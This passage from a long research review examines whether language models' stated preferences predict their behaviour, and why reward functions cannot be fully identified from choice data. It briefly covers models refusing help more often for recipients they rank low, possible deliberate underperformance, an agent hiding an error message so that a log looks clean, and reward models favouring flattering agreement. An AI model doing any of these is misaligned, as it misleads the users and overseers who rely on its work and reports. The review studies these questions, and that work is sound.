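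The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. For example, a winning essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes might save 60 giant pandas. Each model wrote one piece for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces in both orders, without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

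Excluding ties, the piece written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. The judges declared ties in more than half of the 8,400 pairs, so any effect across all pairs would be smaller.

A test that can't detect anything could also produce a result like this, so Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons with the same tasks and judges.

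| First prompt | Second prompt | First piece won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effort request shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. It worked in 25 of the 28 combinations, and it changed the texts in ways that don't depend on the judges' taste. For instance, it lengthened essays by about 17 words, whereas a high-ranked outcome added 0.3. The role comparison shows that the test can detect a one-word change in the prompt, at least for essays and grant abstracts.

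The harmful-outcome condition shows that the models did not simply ignore the line about the sponsor. In this condition, the sponsor would fund something like research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, and the models wrote worse even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. This doesn't show that the models were weighing consequences, since training them to refuse dangerous requests might also make them write poorly whenever such a topic appears.

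The models also had room to improve, since asking them for effort had easily beaten the ordinary prompt. But when offered a high-ranked outcome, they did no better than with the ordinary prompt, winning 48.6% of comparisons. Letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce larger gaps in quality, though the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes that result entirely to the policy domain, where models seem to have written worse essays for policies they ranked low. This is one group out of ten, picked out after the results were known. If the result held up, it would suggest that rankings can affect behaviour for the lowest-ranked outcomes, which start to resemble the harmful ones.

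### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found more transfer, but mostly to behaviour that closely resembled the original question. They had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in the lottery asked the models which of two recipients to give it to. The rankings from the comparisons and from the advice were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

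This result is less surprising because Slama and colleagues measured preferences by asking which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world". A model that answers this question consistently would naturally recommend the same recipient to a donor, whether or not it has a preference about where the money goes. The result still matters to users, because a ranking they have never seen could influence where they donate.

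The refusals are harder to explain as the models answering the same question twice. When the researchers let the models decline to give donation advice, all five declined more often for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Their stated reasons also differed by rank. Three models said the choice was a personal one in 51% to 61% of their refusals for recipients in their bottom quarter, and in 96% to 99% for recipients in their top quarter. A motive to keep money from disliked recipients would produce more refusals for low-ranked recipients, but so would a habit of avoiding controversial organisations, if those also rank low.

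Slama and colleagues then tested whether the models worked better for recipients they preferred. The user would win $1,000 if the model answered a reading-comprehension question correctly, and promised to donate the money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they ranked higher, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. Even where the effect was clearest, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. The model that tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred also refused these questions more often for them, although its donation advice had favoured them.

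There was no detectable effect on harder tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity challenges, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Slama and colleagues compared only ten recipients for each model and acknowledge that they could have missed small differences. Zhou and Ackerman also found in their controls that strongly requesting effort didn't raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. If models already do their best on such tasks, a preference could change their scores only by making them deliberately underperform.

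### Principles and particular cases

Researchers can also test whether a model follows a general principle when making a decision that falls under it. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked older models 23 general questions and then put them in specific situations. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. When put in control of a car, it swerved to hit one person instead of five, but refused to swerve when that would kill two.

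For each question, Gu and colleagues compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often its choices followed it. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that always endorsed a principle and followed it 63% of the time would have a difference of 0.37. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions.

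Some of these gaps aren't contradictions. A person can accept killing one to save five and balk at killing two. Another general question was about whether *people* value looks over money in a partner, while in the specific version the model had to choose a partner as "Peter" or "Kate", so its general answer didn't state its own preference. Comparing the two specific versions is more informative. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner as Peter and the one with the higher income as Kate, though Peter and Kate had the same looks and salary. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender.

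These are all still answers to hypothetical questions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the models Gu and colleagues tested faced no consequences, so the experiment compared two kinds of stated preference. A later section covers *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which makes a related comparison for medical decisions.

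### Missing motives, or values that ignore rewards?

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices don't identify anything like desires, and that seemingly misaligned preferences found this way aren't necessarily a safety concern. Alternatively, the models may have values that don't respond to promised rewards, just as a conscientious surgeon who cares about pandas doesn't operate more carefully when a wildlife charity sponsors the hospital. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences whenever a user needs help.

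Unlike the surgeon, the models weren't already doing their best, because they wrote better when someone asked them to. A writer who wanted to save 1,000 lives and could have tried harder would have done so. The second reading needs a further assumption, such as that the models didn't believe the promise, or that training has tied their effort to instructions so closely that nothing else affects it. In reply to a commenter who thought the models could tell that the scenario was fake, *Do LLMs Have Desires?* cites the effect of harmful outcomes and the models' written reasoning, which rarely expressed suspicion. The essay prompt also told models to focus solely on the topic, which may have encouraged them to disregard the prize. No one has run the experiment on people, who also might not write better to help pandas far away.

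Other studies suggest that models have some stable dispositions, though of another kind. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then begin the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also nearly always preferred questions that called for the kind of text they produce when free to write anything, so their choices matched their behaviour in a different setting. These preferences are about what to do next, and a model could have them without having preferences about things like kayaks or recessions.

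*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar et al., 2026) found that models' ratings of their own motivation for a task predicted whether they would choose it in a separate session. The ratings also correlated with how well the models did the task, at about 0.33. However, a model may rate a task highly because it expects to do it well, as *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out. When Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and promised $1,000 for completing it, models chose it more often, but their work improved only in some cases. Telling them the work was pointless reliably made it worse. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, too, prompts lowered the quality of the work more reliably than prizes raised it.

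Games provide the best evidence that behaviour can reveal something forced choices miss. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated three language models' preferences from 15 choice tests and, separately, from three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. The models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games. Yet a behavioural model fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others. The behavioural model also included habits such as repeating the last move, so shared preferences may account for only part of its success.

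On balance, the first reading explains Zhou and Ackerman's result with fewer assumptions, but only for these outcomes and this kind of work. They did not test the strongest models of the time, and in their writing tasks the models could bring about an outcome only by winning a prize.

An experiment could separate the readings by removing the prize. Suppose an agent is repairing delivery software, and a routine step determines whether a shipment of medicine reaches its destination. Each run involves one country, which the agent ranks either high or low, and no one asks it to compare countries. The shipment fails at first, and the researchers count how many extra steps the agent takes to get it through. If it tries harder for high-ranked countries but still writes no better for a prize, it has a motive that promised rewards don't affect. If it tries no harder, that strengthens the case that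 it merely ranks the countries. In some runs the user should say that the shipment is urgent, to check that the agent can respond to what is at stake.

Researchers could also change the model's activations directly. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma-3-27B that controls which of two tasks the model chooses. Pushing one task up along this direction and the other down moved the chance of choosing the first from about 1% to 99%. If researchers found a similar direction for outcomes, they could push the promised outcome up along it and see whether the essay improved. If the forced choice changed but the essay didn't, that would suggest the direction affects only how the model answers comparisons.

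### What this means for a reward model

A reward model can rank responses, but it takes no actions and so can't have a motive. How its ranking affects behaviour depends on whether developers use the reward model to choose among responses or to train a language model.

For a reward model, transfer means that a preference found on one kind of prompt holds on others. A model that gives "Love" the top score as the greatest thing ever might not score a warm reply above a curt one for a user who has quarrelled with their sister. To find out, a tester would have to run the model on such replies as well.

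Training adds another step, and the formula for ideal training suggests how Zhou and Ackerman's gap could arise. If a reward model scores "save 1,000 people" above "save one person" as an answer to a forced choice, training on those scores makes the language model more likely to give the first answer. When the prompt asks for an essay on bike lanes, the reward model scores the essay. If neither that score nor the starting model's probabilities depend on whether the sponsor promised to help pandas or cockroaches, the ideal trained model writes equally good essays in both cases. It can therefore rank outcomes consistently without writing better essays for the ones it ranks higher. If the sponsor funds bioweapons, however, the reward model may well score full cooperation lower, and the essays would then get worse.

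This explanation is untested. To test it, a researcher could train two copies of a language model, one with a reward that ignores the sponsor's promise when scoring essays and another with a reward that favours better essays for better outcomes. Both rewards would score the forced choices identically. If the explanation is right, the two copies would give the same answers about which outcome is better, but only the second would write better essays for the outcomes it ranks highly.

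## Can different values produce the same coherent behaviour?

Two reward models can have different priorities and still agree about every comparison in their training data. Suppose only two features of a response matter: accuracy, a, and agreement with the user's opinion, g. Each is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Here are two possible reward functions:

R1 = 1.5a + 0.5g

R2 = 0.5a + 1.5g

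R1 gives accuracy three times the weight of agreement, and R2 does the opposite. Suppose every training pair compares a response with both features (1, 1) to one with neither (0, 0). This could happen if the users in the dataset were nearly always right, because a correct answer would then also agree with them. Both functions score the first response 2 and the second 0, so under the Bradley–Terry formula both predict that annotators will choose the first 88% of the time. They have the same training loss, and more pairs of this kind would not distinguish them.

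| Response | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): accurate, agrees | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0): accurate, disagrees | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1): inaccurate, agrees | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0): inaccurate, disagrees | 0 | 0 |

Neither ranking can contain a cycle, so no transitivity test could distinguish R1 from R2. But when the user is mistaken, R1 gives a response that corrects the user a 73% chance of beating one that repeats the mistake, while R2 gives it a 27% chance.

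Any function whose two weights add up to 2 also fits the training data, including 3a − g, which penalises agreement. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes the same problem for language models, where many sets of weights can explain the same preference data if responses are scored by a weighted sum of features.

One new comparison, (1, 0) against (0, 1), would distinguish R1 from R2. Each annotator who picks the accurate response multiplies the odds in favour of R1 by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. If eight out of ten pick it, the odds rise by a factor of about 400. A million more comparisons of (1, 1) with (0, 0) would not change the odds. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat such confusions as a causal problem and recommend targeted interventions because observational data have inherent limits.

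### Changes to a reward that leave choices alone

R1 and R2 are indistinguishable only because nobody has asked a question that would tell them apart. Other reward functions can't be distinguished even by asking every question of a given kind.

The simplest case is adding a constant to every score, which, as an earlier section showed, changes no predicted choice.

Multiplying every score by a positive number also preserves the ranking, but it changes the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Doubling R1 would raise the predicted 88% to 98%. The probabilities change only because the formula assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that estimate a mean and a spread for each response, as the Thurstone formula does. In the earlier example, the horse beat the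 kayak about 92% of the time, and it would still do so if all the means and spreads doubled. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether someone has strong preferences and a lot of noise or weak preferences and little noise.

Fang and colleagues prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per response remove this ambiguity. Suppose one label records whether a response is at least acceptable, set at 0 on the scale, and the other whether it is excellent, set at 1. If a response passes the first threshold 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, its mean and spread must both be 1. In their experiments the labels came from other reward models and from language-model judges, so the scale depends on which responses those systems rate highly.

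A less obvious change applies when an agent takes several steps and collects a reward at each. Let s be the situation before a step, a the action and s′ the situation after it. (From here on, a stands for an action, not accuracy.) The discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each situation, with 0 for the end of the task, and changes the reward to

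R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by the high street or through a park. Either route takes two steps. Arriving by the high street earns 10, and arriving through the park earns 5 because the parcel gets muddy. With γ at 0.9, the high street route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the park route is worth 4.5. If Φ is 20 for the park and 0 everywhere else, entering the park earns 0.9 × 20 = 18, and leaving it to reach the customer earns 5 − 20 = −15. The park route is still worth 18 + 0.9 × (−15) = 4.5.

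The robot behaves exactly as before under the new rewards, because whatever reward it gains on entering a place it loses on leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best. But anyone who looked at the new rewards one step at a time would conclude that the robot wants to visit parks and avoid finishing its deliveries.

A reward model that scores a whole response at once has only one step, from the prompt to the end. The formula then just subtracts a number that depends on the prompt, which is the same arbitrary amount that makes scores on different prompts impossible to compare.

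The last change moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a customer can order a parcel that has a 50% chance of arriving on time. One reward function gives 10 if the parcel is on time and 0 if it is late, while another gives −90 if it is on time and 100 if it is late. Ordering is worth 5 on average under both, so a customer with either reward function will order whenever the alternative is worth less than 5.

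### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows, for several kinds of data, which of these changes would go unnoticed even with unlimited data. A trajectory is a complete sequence of situations and actions, and a fragment is any finite part of one. The table leaves out rewards for steps that can never occur in the data, because no one could learn them.

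| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an agent that always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by an agent that usually picks better actions | Potential shaping, and moving reward between results of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, if Φ is the same at every starting point |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing |
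| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Positive rescaling, and in some environments much more |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Positive rescaling, and potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point |

Whether we can tell different values apart depends on the kind of data we have. We could never distinguish the parcel customers' values by watching what they order, but we could do so immediately by asking each customer to compare a punctual delivery with a late one.

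Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate indicates the size of a preference. An annotator who never makes mistakes will always choose (1, 1) over (0, 0), which shows only that the two weights in the opening example add up to more than zero. If an annotator chooses (1, 1) 88% of the time, that rate shows that the weights add up to 2. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise, and relaxing that assumption produces the ambiguity that Fang and colleagues describe.

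*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where the sizes of rewards matter, not only their order. An agent can play safe and earn 0, or take a gamble that is equally likely to end in a win or a loss of 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse. In both cases winning is better than playing safe and playing safe is better than losing, so error-free comparisons of these outcomes can't show whether the agent should gamble. A comparison between playing safe and the gamble itself would show this.

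Knox and colleagues also show that adding a constant to the reward can change which behaviour is best. If an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, it should reach the goal as quickly as possible. If 2 is added to the reward for each step, the agent gains 1 point per step and should stay away from the goal for as long as it can. Comparisons between sequences of equal length cannot distinguish these two rewards, because the constant adds the same total to both sequences.

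This only seems to conflict with the "nothing" in the table because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths, where the constant would not cancel. Reward models for chatbots are usually trained on single responses to the same prompt, so they fit the case Knox and colleagues describe. If a developer added up such a model's scores over a conversation, a constant that made no difference in training could determine whether a chatbot scores higher by ending the conversation quickly or by prolonging it.

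### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues propose that an ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. An ambiguity that is harmless for one use can therefore be serious for another.

As long as the environment stays the same, most of the changes above are harmless. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two reward functions rank all policies (rules for what to do in each situation) in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive rescaling and moving reward between results of an action. Two such functions are a bit like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, in that neither is more the system's "real" reward than the other.

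A difference in scores that has no effect under one optimiser can change behaviour under another. Doubling all the scores changes nothing if a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but it can change the result of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the blue-sky example, the starting model favoured the vague answer nine to one, and a score advantage of 1.5 for the Rayleigh answer still left the vague one twice as common after training. Doubling the scores raises the advantage to 3, which multiplies the Rayleigh answer's starting odds by about 20 and makes it more than twice as common as the vague one.

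Changing how much the future counts can be worse. If a researcher learned the delivery robot's shaped reward, with its 18 points for entering the park, and then used it with γ at 0.5, the high street would be worth 5 and the park 18 − 7.5 = 10.5, so the robot would take the muddy route. Under the original reward, it would have kept to the high street at either value of γ.

A much smaller change in γ is enough if Φ is large. With Φ at 2,000 for the park, the park route is still worth 4.5 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.89, it is worth about 24, while the high street is worth 8.9.

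The two parcel customers can behave differently when the environment changes. Suppose that either can collect the parcel in person, which is worth 4, and that deliveries become punctual 90% of the time. The customer who likes punctuality keeps ordering, because ordering is now worth 9, while the one who likes lateness stops because it is worth −71.

Skalse and Abate prove that these are not isolated cases. If potential shaping leaves the data unchanged, the data can't guarantee the right behaviour under any other discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. If moving reward between results leaves the data unchanged, the same is true after any change, however small, in how actions lead to results. These proofs cover worst cases. Ordinary training may never produce a bonus of 1,800 points for walking into a park, but if it doesn't, that is because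 of the learning method rather than the data.

The difference between R1 and R2 has no effect while every available response is either (1, 1) or (0, 0). It still doesn't belong in the harmless group, because a user who is wrong, or an optimiser that searches through thousands of responses, will sooner or later produce (1, 0) and (0, 1) responses.

### Trading beliefs against values

Suppose someone has run the missing comparison, and annotators chose the agreeable but inaccurate response 73% of the time. R2 now describes their choices and R1 does not. The annotators may still care only about accuracy and be bad at spotting it, so their choices don't establish that they value agreement more than accuracy.

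A hypothetical annotator gives 4 points to an accurate response and none for agreeing with the user. The annotator can't check the facts, and finds a response more believable when it agrees with the user.

| Response | Judged chance of being accurate | Expected points | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 75% | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 62.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 37.5% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 25% | 1 | 0 |

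The expected points are always exactly 1 higher than R2, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the choices. This annotator will therefore choose between the responses in every pair with the same probabilities as one who values agreement three times as much as accuracy. More comparisons of these four responses won't tell the two annotators apart, because they make the same choices despite their different beliefs. They would still want very different things from an AI system, since only one of them would be upset to learn that it had been flattering people.

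Different values can produce the same behaviour because expected utility multiplies a probability by a value, and choices depend on the product. A 10% chance of losing 100 points and a 50% chance of losing 20 both give an expected loss of 10. If a model adds a safety warning that loses it 5 points, it may be assigning harm a low probability and a large loss, or a high probability and a small loss.

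Philosophers and economists have studied the problem through bets. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a case that the mathematician Robert Aumann put to the statistician Leonard Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and someone wants to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, but money would mean half as much to him without her. To him, a ticket that pays $10 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and one that pays $10 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. An observer who assumes that money matters equally to him either way will wrongly conclude that he puts her chances at two in three, even though his bets are coherent.

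Baccelli also describes a version in which Mr. Smith fails a coherence check although nothing is wrong with his reasoning. Suppose that without his wife he would become more cautious, so that x dollars would be worth √x to him instead of x. He thinks the probability of her death is 0.5, and he can bet on either her death or a one-in-ten event that can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, he prefers the second bet, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, to the first, which is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, he prefers the bet on her death, by 1.5 to 0.9. His bets imply that her death is both less likely and more likely than the other event, which breaks one of the rules Savage used to derive beliefs from choices. Yet he has a definite belief and always maximises expected utility. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs more evidence than choices can supply.

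Something similar happens when people rate an AI agent's work but see only part of it. Suppose an agent either fixes a software error or hides the error message, and the log looks clean either way. If an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the error was fixed, the clean log has an expected value of 8 whether they value fixing at 10 and hiding at −10, or both at 8. An evaluator who hates hidden errors would then give the same ratings as one who doesn't mind them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves more generally that comparisons can't distinguish between reward functions if the rewards evaluators expect from what they saw are the same, or differ only by a constant. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the analysis to other models of what evaluators believe, and shows that the remaining ambiguity does not depend on the true reward.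 A researcher with a good model of those beliefs could therefore work out in advance which differences in values can't be inferred from the ratings.

Some accounts of belief and value that look like rivals may differ only in notation. Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) points out that preferences which fit ordinary probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For instance, if each belief is recorded as the square of the probability, and the agent takes the square root before multiplying by utility, its choices stay the same. Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* asks whether such alternatives are different psychologies or the same one in another notation. The squared beliefs seem to be the same psychology, since they can be converted back without loss. Mr. Smith's case is different, because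 his wife might decide whether to have the operation based on what he believes.

Telling the annotator which responses are accurate would expose the difference between the two explanations, and a later section covers experiments of that kind.

### Trading goals against mistakes

To infer values from behaviour, a researcher also needs an account of how values lead to behaviour, including the mistakes a system makes in pursuing them. With a different account of the mistakes, the researcher would infer different values from the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a system that always picks the option with the highest score under R1 makes the same choices as one that tries to maximise −R1 but always picks the option with the lowest score under −R1.

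More realistic mistakes cause the same problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

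Suppose a second person doesn't discount at all, gets 1 point of enjoyment from owning a membership card, and values the benefits of exercise at only 10. Joining and going home is worth 1, while joining and exercising is worth 1 − 16 + 10 = −5, so this person also joins and goes home. Getting them both to exercise would help only the first person, who has a goal and fails to pursue it, because the second already gets exactly what they want.

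Someone with the first person's values might also foresee their own weakness and never join, and so look like a person with no interest in fitness. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly all environments where the task must end, a reward function can explain unlimited observations of a hyperbolic discounter and still recommend the wrong actions to someone who discounts in the standard way. This may matter for language models too, since GPT-4o's choices between sums of money fitted a hyperbolic curve.

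The assumption about how people compare behaviours can have a similar effect. Knox and colleagues describe two short clips of a car. In one, it speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second. If a researcher assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, this preference implies that scraping a wall is better than driving without touching anything. If the researcher instead assumes that people judge the driver's decisions, it implies that crashes are bad. Knox and colleagues found that the second assumption predicted people's choices better in a simple delivery game. The two assumptions coincide for single responses that start from the same prompt and end the task, so the difference matters mainly for agents that take many steps.

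Some wrong assumptions don't change the ranking. For example, if annotators are noisier than the formula assumes, all the score differences shrink by the same factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) show that, similarly, assuming the wrong noise level in demonstrations only rescales the inferred reward. But they also show that this is the only error in that model that is certain to preserve the ranking of policies.

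According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that learning the goals and the mistakes together from the same behaviour always allows degenerate solutions when the learner prefers simple explanations. The next section examines this preference.

### What coherence does rule out

Coherence checks are still informative. If a tester compares ten responses in every possible pair and allows no ties, the answers can form about 35 trillion patterns, and only one in 9.7 million of those is free of cycles. Passing the check therefore rules out almost every pattern, but it leaves 3.6 million different rankings that the check can't distinguish.

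The four responses in the opening example allow 64 patterns, of which 24 have no cycles. Knowing that (1, 1) beats (0, 0) leaves 12, including both R1 and R2. Comparing (1, 0) with (0, 1) then rules out six of the 12, including exactly one of R1 and R2.

A failed check can rule out more than a passed one. Suppose a judge reliably prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), (0, 1) to some third response, and the third response to (1, 0). No single fixed ordering of the responses fits these choices, so R1, R2, 3a − g and every other way of giving each response one score are ruled out, even after rescaling or shaping. The judge might still be switching between several orderings, or have a fixed goal and make systematic mistakes in pursuing it. The tester may also have treated two different options as the same one.

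A tester with a particular interpretation in mind can require more than the absence of cycles. R1 and R2 each add a fixed reward for agreement, whether or not the response is accurate. R1 predicts that (1, 1) will beat (1, 0) 62% of the time and that (0, 1) will beat (0, 0) equally often. R2 predicts 82% for both. If the actual figures were 62% for the first comparison and 82% for the second, the ranking could still be free of cycles, but no function with fixed weights for the two features would fit, including R1 and R2.

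## Does choosing the most coherent or simplest interpretation find the right one?

When several interpretations explain the same behaviour, a researcher could choose the one whose parts fit together best, or the one with the shortest description. Neither rule is enough to find the right interpretation, because wrong ones can be just as coherent and just as short. Choosing by coherence has picked out mostly correct answers in some recent experiments, but those experiments used a language model that had already learned strong expectations about correct answers from human text.

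### Coherence plus charity

The philosopher David Lewis described the general problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Suppose we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including what he would do in any situation. Lewis asked how those facts could determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

One of Lewis's constraints, the closest to a coherence check, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This constraint is too weak by itself to identify his actual beliefs and desires. Suppose Karl opens an umbrella whenever it rains. This is reasonable if he wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep rain off, but it is also reasonable if he wants to get wet and believes that umbrellas funnel rain onto people.

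Lewis therefore added a principle of charity, under which Karl should have roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had if we had lived his life. The same way of learning from evidence should lead from our experience to our beliefs and from Karl's experience to his. The same basic values, given our different upbringings, should lead to our desires and to his. Nobody with ordinary experience would come to think that umbrellas soak people, so charity rules out the second interpretation. Lewis's other principles connect Karl's beliefs to what he says and limit what his sentences can mean.

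Under the principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that the person being interpreted started out with much the same values as the interpreter did. That is reasonable for a person, but a researcher studying a reward model is trying to find out whether its scores reflect human values, so they can't assume that they do. If a model gives higher scores to answers that are both longer and more thorough, a charitable interpreter would probably infer that it rewards thoroughness, because a person would, even though it may be rewarding length.

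### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest interpretation doesn't work either, although simplicity looks like a more neutral criterion. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every situation. The proof assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help.

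The person from the previous section joins a gym and then goes home without exercising. The first row of the table gives the intended explanation, and four other pairs produce exactly the same behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Intended: discounts the future hyperbolically | Intended: health is worth the effort |
| Does what this person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
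| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what this person would do, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what this person would do, 0 for anything else |
| Does what the intended planner would do if every reward changed sign | The intended rewards with every sign changed |

If the reward is 0 for everything, the person wants nothing. If it is 1 for whatever they do, as in Shah's construction, they are perfectly rational and always get what they want. If it is −1 for whatever they do, they always fail to get what they want. In the last row, the person hates being healthy, so going home without exercising gets them what they want.

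Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Suppose that program takes a million bits. The pair with zero reward needs the same program and a short instruction to ignore the reward, which might add 100 bits. The two pairs that look only at immediate reward need the program and a short routine for comparing actions. All three are close to the minimum length. Changing the signs in the intended pair takes only a few more instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the intended one.

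The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the intended pair has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which basic steps, such as finding the largest number or changing a sign, take short programs. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as a program for the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three extreme pairs, but not the reversed pair or pairs that mix the extreme ones.

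Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is probably longer than the extreme ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that. They present this as a conjecture because they have no formal definition of a reasonable pair. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, an intended pair that is 50 bits longer than a wrong one starts out about 10¹⁵ times less probable. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the intended pair from the reversed one, because they are about equally simple. A system that acted on the reversed pair would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

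### Adding assumptions about the person

Standard reward-model training avoids this tie because the Bradley–Terry assumption fixes the planner in advance. If the intended rewards predict that people will choose one response over another 88% of the time, the reversed rewards predict 12% and zero rewards predict 50%, so data on people's choices can rule out the reversed and zero rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they specify what counts as a mistake and can't be established by observation alone. They think it is too strong to assume that people are rational apart from random noise, since many human mistakes are systematic. But people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find the weakest assumptions that would be enough to infer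 what people want. A later section covers attempts to estimate preferences and errors together.

One proposal is to assume more about human psychology. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A Bayesian model of Ben's mind starts with probabilities for his beliefs and desires and updates them when he acts. If he is known to hate anchovies, it is more likely that he misread the label. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) suggests extending such models by inferring some values from others. People value many things as means to something else, and a list of utilities leaves out those connections.

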